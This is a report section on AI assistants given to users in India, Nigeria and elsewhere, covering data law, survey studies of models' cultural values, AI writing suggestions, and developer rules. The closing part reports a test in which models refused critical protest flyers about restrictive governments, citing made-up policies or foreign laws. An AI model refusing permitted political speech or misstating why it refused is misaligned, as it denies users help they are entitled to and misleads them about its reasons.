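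OpenAI could measure how much Indian consumer chats improve ChatGPT by training two versions of a model, one with those chats and one without, and comparing them on new questions in Hindi, Hinglish and Odia. It may well have done so. Until it publishes such results, the claim that free users in India greatly improved ChatGPT is a guess, although the data OpenAI may collect from them is publicly documented.

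### India's new data law arrives late

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government did not issue the rules needed to implement it until 13 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI's free year began. The rules immediately set up the regulator, the Data Protection Board. A system of registered "consent managers", companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed in November 2026. The main duties start in May 2027.

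By then, every free year of ChatGPT Go that people claimed in the first six months will have ended. So for most of the period in which AI companies gave away subscriptions, India had only older, much narrower privacy rules, which mainly covered data such as passwords, financial details and medical records.

The new Act will apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in India. A company will generally need consent that is free, specific, informed and unconditional, and the person must give it through "a clear affirmative action". The company must provide a notice explaining what data it wants and why, and let people read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, which do not include Bhili. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

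Training on chats by default seems hard to reconcile with this. Someone who types a question has clearly agreed to let ChatGPT read and answer it, but not obviously to let OpenAI train its next model on it. Failing to find an opt-out switch is not an affirmative action. Unlike European law, the Act has no general exception for a company's "legitimate interests".

OpenAI and Google could make two arguments under the Act. The Act permits a company to use data that a person has volunteered for a stated purpose if she has not objected, and a company might state the purpose broadly enough to include improving the service. The Act also exempts research and statistical work that leads to no decision about a particular person, and training a model resembles such work in some ways. Neither argument seems very strong when applied to a commercial chatbot's whole user base, but the Board and the courts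 have not ruled on either.

Chats from before May 2027 will get weaker protection. If a person had already consented, the company only has to send her a notice and may keep using her data until she withdraws consent. If the Board accepts that users who never changed a default setting had consented, a company could keep the free-year chats of everyone who ignores the notice. Even if a user withdraws, the influence of her messages is hard to remove from a model already trained on them, because training spreads it over billions of numbers.

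The Act's rules on children will be a bigger problem for the companies. It treats everyone under 18 as a child, requires verifiable consent from a parent, and forbids tracking children's behaviour or aiming advertisements at them, with some exceptions for schools and health care. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13. A company that followed the Act strictly would need consent from the parents of millions of teenagers, and teenagers who use their parents' phones could give that consent themselves.

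The rules may also lead companies to keep some data for longer, because they require a company to hold personal data and logs of its use for at least a year so that the government can ask for them in certain cases, including national security. A user who deletes a ChatGPT conversation today can expect it to be gone in about a month, but from May 2027 the company may have to keep it for a year. The central government can exempt its own agencies from most of the Act, so the farmer with a complaint about local officials gains protection from Google but little from the state.

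The Board can fine a company up to ₹2.5 billion, or about $28 million, for failing to protect data properly, but none of that money goes to users who suffer harm. The maximum fine is large for an Indian start-up but small for Google.

### Nigeria's law is already in force

Nigeria's Data Protection Act took effect in June 2023 and covers foreign companies that handle the data of people in Nigeria. Meta AI launched there ten months later, so the law has applied to its Nigerian users' data from the start.

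Nigeria's law is more flexible than India's about training AI on users' chats. A company may rely on consent, though silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. It may also rely on its legitimate interests, if these don't override people's rights and people would reasonably expect the use. Meta could argue that users expect an AI company to learn from chats. Nigerians have the right to object, and the company must then stop unless it can show a stronger reason to continue.

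Nigeria's penalties grow with the size of the company. For a major company, the maximum is 2% of yearly revenue or ₦10 million (about $7,000), whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation.

Two Nigerian regulators have penalised Meta, partly over its use of personal data. The competition and consumer protection commission fined it $220 million in July 2024, partly for using WhatsApp users' data without proper consent. The fine, which a tribunal upheld in April 2025, is nearly eight times the most that India's new Board could impose for a single failure to protect data. In February 2025 Nigeria's data protection commission ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million, partly over advertising based on users' behaviour. Meta went to court, and the two sides later settled.

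Neither case concerned an AI assistant, so it is still unclear how Nigeria would treat training AI on users' chats. A regulator could start by asking Meta how many Nigerian conversations it has trained on, in which languages, and how a user in Kano could object.

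## Measuring whose values the answers express

Data protection law covers what users tell an AI company but barely regulates the opinions they get back. A student in Lucknow who asks a chatbot whether to marry before finishing her degree will get an answer that favours some values over others, and she cannot easily tell whose values those are. Researchers have tried to find out by giving models the same questionnaires that pollsters give people.

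Most of these studies use the World Values Survey (WVS), which since 1981 has repeatedly asked people in many countries about religion, family, work, morals and government. The latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries and territories, typically with more than 1,000 respondents in each.

### Turning answers into a distance

Suppose interviewers ask people in one country whether adults have a duty to care for their ageing parents. A researcher then asks a model the same question a hundred times and compares the two sets of answers.

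| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Model, no country named | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Difference | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Model with country prompting | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Difference from the people | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The first set of differences adds up to 120 percentage points. Researchers halve the sum because it counts every mismatched answer twice, once as missing from one option and once as extra in another. This gives a distance of 0.60, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (no overlap).

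The researcher next tries country prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country would. The model now strongly agrees every time, and the distance falls to 0.30. By this measure the model is twice as good, but its answers no longer reflect any disagreement within the country, where three people in ten did not strongly agree.

The usual measure for ordered options, the Wasserstein distance, makes the flattened answers look even better. It is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the people's, divided by the longest possible move. In this example, the distance falls from 0.53 to 0.13.

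Some researchers discard the disagreement within each country before they score a model. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) score models on 18 countries and treat each country's most common answer as the correct one. A model that always answered "strongly agree" would get full marks on the question about parents.

### GPT models and the average Finn

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) is the best-known early study. It compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey data from 107 countries and territories, using ten questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and its European sister survey. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression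 values, such as tolerance and protecting the environment. The other runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones.

The answers of all five models placed them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Tao and colleagues had told the models to answer as "an average human being", but GPT-4o's answers most resembled those from Finland, which has about 1/250 of India's population.

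They suggest three possible causes: their English prompts, training text that over-represents some societies, and the values of OpenAI's American staff. Human feedback may also have played a part, since GPT-3.5 gave much more secular answers than GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it. But OpenAI also changed other things between those models, so the comparison doesn't show whether human feedback caused the difference.

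Country prompting cut GPT-4o's mean distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which the model had matched closely without the prompt. When asked to answer as a Finn, it may have exaggerated whatever it associates with Finland.

Telling a model to answer as someone with a particular job shifts its answers less than telling it to answer as someone from a particular country. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five newer open-weight models to answer as people in 234 occupations and placed the answers on the same map. The answers were more secular for accountants and more traditional for theologians, but those for most fields stayed on the self-expression side of the map, many near Protestant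 Europe.

### What newer models do with a user's country

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used a larger set of 144 questions from the latest World Values Survey wave, covering all 66 countries. They asked eight models, including GPT-5, to state what percentage of answers each option should get. GPT-5 matched the average country best, scoring 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

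The most detailed country results are for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. It scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar, which puts it about twice as far from Egyptians as from Americans. It scored only 0.82 for China, slightly lower than GPT-5.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test for ordinary users. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, on 101 WVS questions. The questions covered 13 countries: Argentina, Britain, Canada, China, Colombia, Egypt, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Russia and the United States.

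They asked each question in four ways. The first was in the local language and named no country. The second added a statement such as "I am from Kenya". The third told the model to answer as if it were from Kenya, and the fourth asked how it thought someone from Kenya would answer. The table shows how much closer each version brought the model to the people surveyed, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the model moved further away. The distances in English ranged from about 0.31 to 0.37.

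| Model | Local language only | User says where they are from | Answer as if from the country | Predict an answer from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

People write to ChatGPT in their own language or mention where they live, but few tell it to pretend to be Kenyan. Using the local language and mentioning the country were the two prompt changes that did least to bring the answers closer to that country's opinions. GPT-5.4 moved ten times as far towards a country's opinions when asked to predict them as when the user mentioned the country. The model evidently contains more information about what Jordanians or Indians think than it uses when one of them asks for its view.

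An Indian user can't count on getting answers that reflect Indian values just by telling an assistant she is Indian. That isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who asks an assistant what it thinks isn't asking for the majority opinion in her country, which she probably already knows.

The levels in this study are less informative than the changes. Its 21,008 answers work out to one per combination of model, version, country and question, and one answer can't match a population whose members disagree. In the invented example, even the best single answer would leave a distance of 0.13. Gemini also gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions, mostly because it refused, so its narrow lead over GPT-5.4 is based on fewer answers.

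Studies disagree about the effect of language. Liu and colleagues found that switching from English to a country's own language brought models' answers closer to that country's in over 82% of comparisons, while Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit and sometimes harm. Their methods differed in several ways. Liu and colleagues asked models for percentages and compared them with those of a single country, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer with the answers of everyone surveyed in the language, which for Arabic mixes several countries. Writing in Hindi might give a Hindi speaker answers slightly closer to Indian views, but the effect is too uncertain to count on.

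All four models did best on religion and much worse at judging how far people trust their institutions. GPT-5.4 considerably overestimated the trust that Indians reported in the survey, and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. Such a mistake could matter if an assistant sends a farmer with a land dispute straight to an office that he and his neighbours have learned to avoid.

### Local models do not always have local values

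The evidence so far doesn't show that models built in countries such as India or China match local values better than foreign models do. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Airavata, a Hindi model, on the Indian questions. When asked to predict Indians' answers, it moved 0.031 closer to them, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4 and 0.108 for Gemini. Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from the Arab countries' answers.

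*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese open-weight model on survey data from those three countries. No model did best on respondents from its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was further from Chinese respondents than any other model was from respondents in any of the countries.

These local and open models are much smaller than GPT-5.4, and size may explain their results more than origin does. A large Indian model trained on plenty of Indian text and feedback could do better, but developers can't assume it will. Czolgowski and Iyasele also gave the Polish model extra training on the five groups it represented worst, which reduced its errors for all five. After this training, the group with the worst results changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

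### The poorest countries are mostly missing

None of the 13 countries in the Wedgwood study is in the World Bank's low-income group. The poorest, Kenya and India, are lower-middle-income. The latest WVS wave covered Ethiopia but not Malawi, Mozambique or Sierra Leone. Tao and colleagues used data going back to 2005, when the survey also covered a few other very poor countries, such as Rwanda. Most of the countries where free assistants could matter most have no recent WVS data to compare a model with.

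Researchers could run a similar test in Malawi, Mozambique and Sierra Leone using questions from Afrobarometer, an African survey network that regularly polls people there. They would have to choose the questions carefully. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a 2026 study of European opinion discussed below, cites earlier research warning that WVS value scales don't compare well outside rich democracies, because the same question can mean different things to different people.

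The WVS can easily miss small language groups, even in countries it covers. It translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as a first language. Bhili speakers make up less than 1% of India's population, so they may well have had to answer in a second language, if interviewers reached them at all.

### How disagreement disappears

Some real models behave like the invented one that strongly agreed every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested six small open-weight models on 31 WVS questions and 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia and Tajikistan. They gave each model descriptions of real respondents, with details such as country, age, sex, education and social class, and asked it to answer as each person. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on answers from other respondents in the same countries.

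Fine-tuning brought every model closer to the real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. It also made the models' imitations of people from different countries more alike. Real respondents from different countries differed by 37.9 on the scale used, while the imitations differed by 17.5 to 31.2 before fine-tuning and by less than 11 afterwards. One version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.5, which means it gave nearly the same answer whichever country the person it was imitating came from.

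That score compares people in different countries, so it can't show what happens to disagreement within a country. Two simpler counts give a better indication. About half of real respondents chose the most common answer to a question, and the fine-tuned models chose it more often. Real respondents used 3.6 different options on average, while the models used a little over two before fine-tuning and barely more than one after.

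The models therefore lost much of the variety when Zhang and colleagues only described a person to them, before any fine-tuning. This is the better evidence about country prompting, since ordinary users can change a prompt but cannot fine-tune ChatGPT. However, the models tested had only four to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may keep more of the variety.

Flattened answers don't necessarily match the most common human answer. When asked how often they attend religious services, 39% of human respondents chose the most common of seven answers, but one fine-tuned model converged on an answer that only 6% had chosen.

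Large models can also understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede in 20 languages and found that the models' portrayals of different countries' values clustered near a global average.

Within a country, a model's answers tend to be closest to those of people with more money and education. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey to compare the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They asked every model each question 20 times and used its most common answer. Education, income, occupation and religion all affected how well the models matched a person. Fifteen such characteristics together explained about as much of the variation in this match as the person's country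 did.

If the same holds in India, an assistant's values may seem familiar to an engineer in Bengaluru and odd to a farm labourer in Bihar, and a single national score would not show this difference. But the evidence is European, and wealth and religion may be related differently in India.

### Sri Lanka's own list of values

Researchers can also write a test for a single country. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 people in Sri Lanka, a lower-middle-income country, in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They started with 51 possible values, some from international surveys and some suggested by AI models, and kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed. These include hospitality, modesty, resilience and patriotism.

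They used these to build 1,000 questions in Sinhala and English. Each describes a situation and offers two statements, and the model must say whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. Sri Lankan students checked the answers.

The best models scored as high in Sinhala as in English. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, got 95% right in both languages, and Grok 4.3 got 92%. Others did much worse in Sinhala. Meta's Llama 3.3 dropped from 81% in English to 64% in Sinhala, and Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, dropped from 71% to 29%.

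A model whose score halves when the language changes probably has trouble with Sinhala more than with Sri Lankan values. Muthugala and colleagues also told the models to judge by Sri Lankan or universal standards, and the wording made little difference. Many of the 40 values, such as health and determination, are popular nearly everywhere. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can reason about everyday morality in Sinhala, but weaker evidence that it understands what is distinctive about Sri Lanka.

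The list itself is also unreliable. The 205 people volunteered online, which probably left out many older, poorer and rural Sri Lankans. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a value with 53% support in the survey might not have majority support among Sri Lankans. Keeping only majority values has the same weakness as the flattened model, because it leaves out things that matter greatly to a minority. Tamil speakers could answer the survey, but the test doesn't exist in Tamil.

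Training on Sri Lankan examples raised the Sinhala score of a small model, a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 49% to 84%. The same training lowered a Cohere model's score from 66% to 41%. A ministry that pays for local training should test the new model before replacing an existing one with it.

### The objection that the answers are mostly noise

All of this assumes that a model has fairly steady values, which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

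Telling models to answer as people from a particular country also worked badly. With a standard prompt, their answers were about six times as far from those of real respondents as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised for the task, they were about twice as far. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model told to imitate it.

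Part of that gap may come from the method. Countries' average answers lie towards the middle of the scale, while a model that picks one option gives a whole number, so the averages will look closer to each other than to the model's answer. That could explain some of the twofold gap, but a sixfold gap is harder to explain this way.

Some researchers have claimed that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it every time, so the ranking seems to have come from the forced choice.

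Tao and colleagues averaged responses across ten versions of their prompt and saw no systematic effect from any of them. But those versions only replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". None reversed the options, so the test doesn't address the objection.

Three studies using different methods all found that models' answers were broadly closer to those of people in richer Western countries. Tao and colleagues used ten questions and a map, Liu and colleagues asked for percentages on 144 questions, and Wightman and colleagues used a different survey and repeated everything 20 times. Random noise would not consistently produce this pattern, but a bias shared by all three studies could. Each relied mainly on English prompts, though English is also the language many educated Indians use with ChatGPT.

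Some models are also much more consistent than others. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek V4. Asking each question once may be acceptable for Claude but is close to useless for DeepSeek.

Khan and colleagues say that their work doesn't make such tests "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance and try to overturn their own results. The large gaps, such as GPT-4o's between Finland and Jordan, seem credible. But Kenya's ranking just above Colombia, or a gain of 0.007 from mentioning one's country, could easily change if someone listed the options in a different order.

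### Do survey answers predict advice?

Users rarely ask an assistant to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, but they do ask for advice, such as what to tell a mother-in-law who wants the baby baptised. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in such conversations. There is some evidence that people's answers to these surveys correlate with their behaviour, but a model doesn't necessarily produce survey answers the same way it composes advice.

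There is little evidence on whether a model's numerical answers predict its advice, and what exists is not encouraging. Khan and colleagues rewrote job applications to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, then had models choose between them. The models' preferences changed a great deal when they had to explain their reasoning first. Since assistants usually explain themselves when they give advice, a number given without explanation may be a poor guide to what they would recommend.

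The Sri Lankan study also compared multiple-choice answers with writing. The Cohere model that got worse at the multiple-choice test after local training became the best at writing short English explanations of Sri Lankan values. Someone choosing a model for a school or helpline by the test alone could pick the wrong one.

Contamination is a further problem and will probably grow. Wightman and colleagues point out that models have very likely been trained on the World Values Survey questions, the published results and papers about using the questions to test AI. A company could therefore raise its model's score without changing the advice the model gives, because a model can respond differently to questions that were in its training data.

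A direct test would use real requests. Researchers could collect a few hundred dilemmas from users in Kenya and India, such as whether a young woman should take a job in another city against her parents' wishes, and ask local people of different ages and incomes to judge the chatbots' replies. This would cost more than giving a model a questionnaire, but it would evaluate the kind of answers users actually receive.

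It would also force researchers to decide what a good answer is. A small distance from public opinion isn't always desirable. In several countries, most WVS respondents say that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. An assistant that matched their views would tell a woman competing for a scarce job that a man has more right to it. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether models should move closer to a country's views.

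The assistant would probably be more useful to the woman with the job offer if it understood what her family is likely to expect, what she might lose by refusing them, and what other women in her position have done. It could understand all that and still leave the decision to her. Measuring how far its answers are from the average Indian's doesn't show whether it does either.

### Writing with an American assistant

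A model's values matter more if they influence the people who use it. The clearest evidence that they can comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key.

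GPT-4o's suggestions were American by default. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although it adapted once a writer had typed something Indian. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans. The AI wrote about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays.

With AI suggestions, Indians finished 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted and had to correct suggestions in slightly more of their tasks.

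The essays from the two countries also became more alike. The average similarity in meaning between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a standard measure. Agarwal and colleagues overstate the statistical significance of this result because they treated thousands of essay pairs as independent when the essays came from only 118 people.

In another test, which is easier to interpret, they trained a simple program to classify each piece as written by an Indian or an American. Across all topics, its accuracy fell from 90.6% for pieces written without AI to 83.5% for pieces written with it. On the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the program could barely distinguish Indians' AI-assisted emails from Americans'.

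AI suggestions shifted Indians' writing toward that of unaided Americans more than they shifted Americans' writing toward that of unaided Indians, though both effects were small. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain this, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indians' essays.

Some of what was lost with AI was specific detail. One participant writing without AI described Diwali as the worship of the goddess Laxmi, with earthen lamps and four days of sweets and firecrackers. Another, writing with AI, described family gatherings, gifts and a time full of happiness, which could also describe Christmas. Three people in the Indian group with AI named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none in the Indian group without it, though these numbers are too small to prove much.

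The participants were fluent in English and mostly had degrees, and they were using autocomplete, not a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a whole email writes less of it themselves, but can also ask for an Indian tone. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Some users may also welcome the change. An applicant in Pune writing to an American employer might want to sound American, and not every difference from American English is worth keeping. The harm is greater when the writer doesn't notice the change, or when the reader is an Indian manager who expects more courtesy than the AI includes.

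### Whether the change lasts

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) later tested whole drafts in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three difficult emails to a boss in their own language. The employees wrote one without help, one with a blunt AI draft available and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft available. Without AI, the Japanese participants wrote more politely and apologised more than the Americans. Both groups moved towards the style of the AI draft when they had one, and they moved furthest when it clashed with their own habits.

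A very deferential draft changed Americans' emails as well, so the problem is less specifically Western than critics often suggest. The result also shows that people don't simply edit out a style that feels foreign. But the researchers picked the drafts with the greatest contrast, so ordinary drafts should have a weaker effect. The models they used also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so they adjust somewhat without the user asking.

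Neither writing experiment followed participants afterwards. They may have accepted a draft because it was convenient and then gone back to their own style.

The evidence for a lasting effect concerns opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated moral questions before and after talking to a chatbot set up to shift their judgments in a particular direction. Their ratings moved towards the chatbot's position by more than a comparison group's ratings changed over the same period, and the effect lasted at least two weeks.

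That chatbot was meant to persuade people, whereas ChatGPT isn't normally meant to persuade anyone to adopt Finnish values, so a single ordinary conversation should have less influence. On the other hand, someone with a free subscription may have hundreds of conversations in a year, many about family, money or work, and may not think of any as an argument to resist. It is unknown whether small nudges add up over that time or cancel out.

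India would be a good place to study this, because some of Jio's free Gemini subscriptions still have more than a year to run. Researchers could ask heavy and light users to write an email without AI help and answer a few questions about family duty, then repeat both tasks a year later. The two groups would differ in education and much else, so the study would have to compare how each person changed, and even then it could not rule out other causes. Reminding a random group of customers to use their subscriptions would better isolate the chatbot's effect.

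## Local law, developer rules and human rights

If an assistant can change how people write, and perhaps what they believe, its behavior matters when a country's laws, its majority opinion and the developer's rules conflict. A Thai student may ask for a joke about the king that could put the student in prison, and a young Ugandan may ask whether being gay is an illness. The main standards an assistant could be expected to follow are the law and opinion of the user's country, the developer's published rules, and international human rights.

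### The case for each standard

The argument for local law is mostly about consent. Indians elect the parliament that makes their laws, but not OpenAI's policy staff. Local laws can also protect people from harms that an American company might overlook. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a fetus, because many families used them to abort girls, and an assistant that ignored Indian law might treat a request for such a test as routine. Majority opinion has less authority than law, but it is a reasonable guide to manners and family duties, where models' answers seem to lean towards the views of richer Western countries.

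The argument for the developer's rules is that one published set, applied everywhere, is hard for any one government to change. A user in Kampala should get the same facts as a user in California. Outsiders can also compare the rules with what the assistant does. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that publication lets people see which of Claude's behaviours are "intended versus unintended". A company has to write some rules anyway, because no law covers most of what people ask a chatbot.

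No company or single government owns human rights standards. India and Uganda have both joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects free expression, privacy and equal treatment. Because their governments promised these rights to their own citizens, the treaty is less of a foreign imposition than rules written by an AI developer in San Francisco. The treaty binds only governments, but under the UN's voluntary principles on business, companies should respect the same rights and look for ways to honour them when local law conflicts with them.

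Each standard also has a weakness. Some governments pass laws to protect themselves from criticism, companies can rewrite their rules at any time, and no treaty settles whether a woman should take a job against her parents' wishes. In practice, companies combine all three standards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes "red-line principles" that apply wherever its models run, such as a promise not to allow uses that erode "participation in civic processes". In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says that an assistant should respect local laws and reflect local norms and values, but that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone, not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in the same response what type of information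 is missing and why. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, but the changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities.

On contested moral questions, the Spec tells models to give context, such as laws and cultural views, and usually not to take a side. It makes an exception for ideas that conflict with fundamental human rights, with slavery as the example.

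Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh many considerations, including the rule of law, personal freedom and the protection of vulnerable groups. On divisive issues, Claude should normally give balanced information without volunteering an opinion, but it should state clear facts even when they are unwelcome. Anthropic also warns Claude against reducing the world's cultural differences. Claude should tell users what it can't help with but need not say why, which is a weaker promise than OpenAI's.

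OpenAI's rule is easier to check. A tester could ask ChatGPT the same question from Thailand and from Australia, compare the facts in the answers, and see whether a notice explained anything missing. Anthropic's approach may handle unusual cases better, but an outsider will struggle to prove that a particular refusal violated it. Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN committee that monitors the Covenant, argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic addressed its document mainly to Claude and underplayed the effects on people. OpenAI, by contrast, says it wrote the Spec primarily for human readers.

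Written rules also show only what a developer intends. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, so someone has to test how the models actually behave.

### Ten models and a protest flyer

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the largest published test of how models treat criticism of different governments. The Board is a panel of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. Researchers questioned ten models from six companies for the test in March 2026.

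The researchers chose ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against it or rarely enforce them. In each place they picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

The researchers then sent every model seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing that violence. The researchers repeated each request five times, for a total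 of 14,000 attempts. Technical errors stopped 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

Software classified the responses as refusals or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample. A flyer that praised its target or was neutral counted as a refusal, since the user had asked for criticism.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table lists the eight models for which the Board reports both rates in its text and omits the other two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini.

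| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 2.8 to 27, because there were only ten jurisdictions, but even the low end is a large difference. The raw figures give a ratio of only about 3.2 because they mix models that refuse often with models that never refuse.

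The gap appeared only for critical material. Models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

Some refusals cited policies that do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five flyers against Turkey's President Erdoğan. One refusal cited a rule against targeting world leaders "regardless of country", but the model produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not break Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the king. A model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused, but users may well believe it.

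Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It is a democracy with strong protection for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise its leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. (The Board's Taiwan figures for several other models conflict with its main results, apparently because it mixed up some rows, but its figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent.) Taiwanese law can't explain this. The model may have reacted to signs of political sensitivity, which Taiwan shares with many countries that have harsh speech laws.

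When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The reasoning behind these answers against protesting was often about danger, though they can look like loyalty to dictators. Risk came up in 57% of the answers against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12% in permissive ones. DeepSeek's models are an exception on China. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable.

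### What the Board's design leaves open

The Board asked all its questions in English from one address in Australia. It accessed the models directly through cloud services, turned off the extra safety filters, and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. A Jio customer who opens the Gemini app gets Google's instructions and filters, and may ask in Hindi. The Board says it did not simulate this experience.

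None of the ten jurisdictions is in Africa, South Asia or the World Bank's low-income group, so the study can't show how models treat critics of the governments of India, Uganda or Malawi. The study also used older models. Both Claude versions date from 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution, so their refusals aren't evidence of how well Claude follows it.

The Board puts too much weight on the Australian address. It argues that the models extended foreign speech laws to a user in a free country, but a model reached in this way normally doesn't receive the user's address. The flyer request began by mentioning a protest in a country such as Saudi Arabia, so a model could reasonably respond as if the user was there and might go to prison for carrying the flyer. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. Still, concern for the user's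 safety calls for a warning rather than a refusal, which would also deny help to an exile in Brisbane who faces no such risk.

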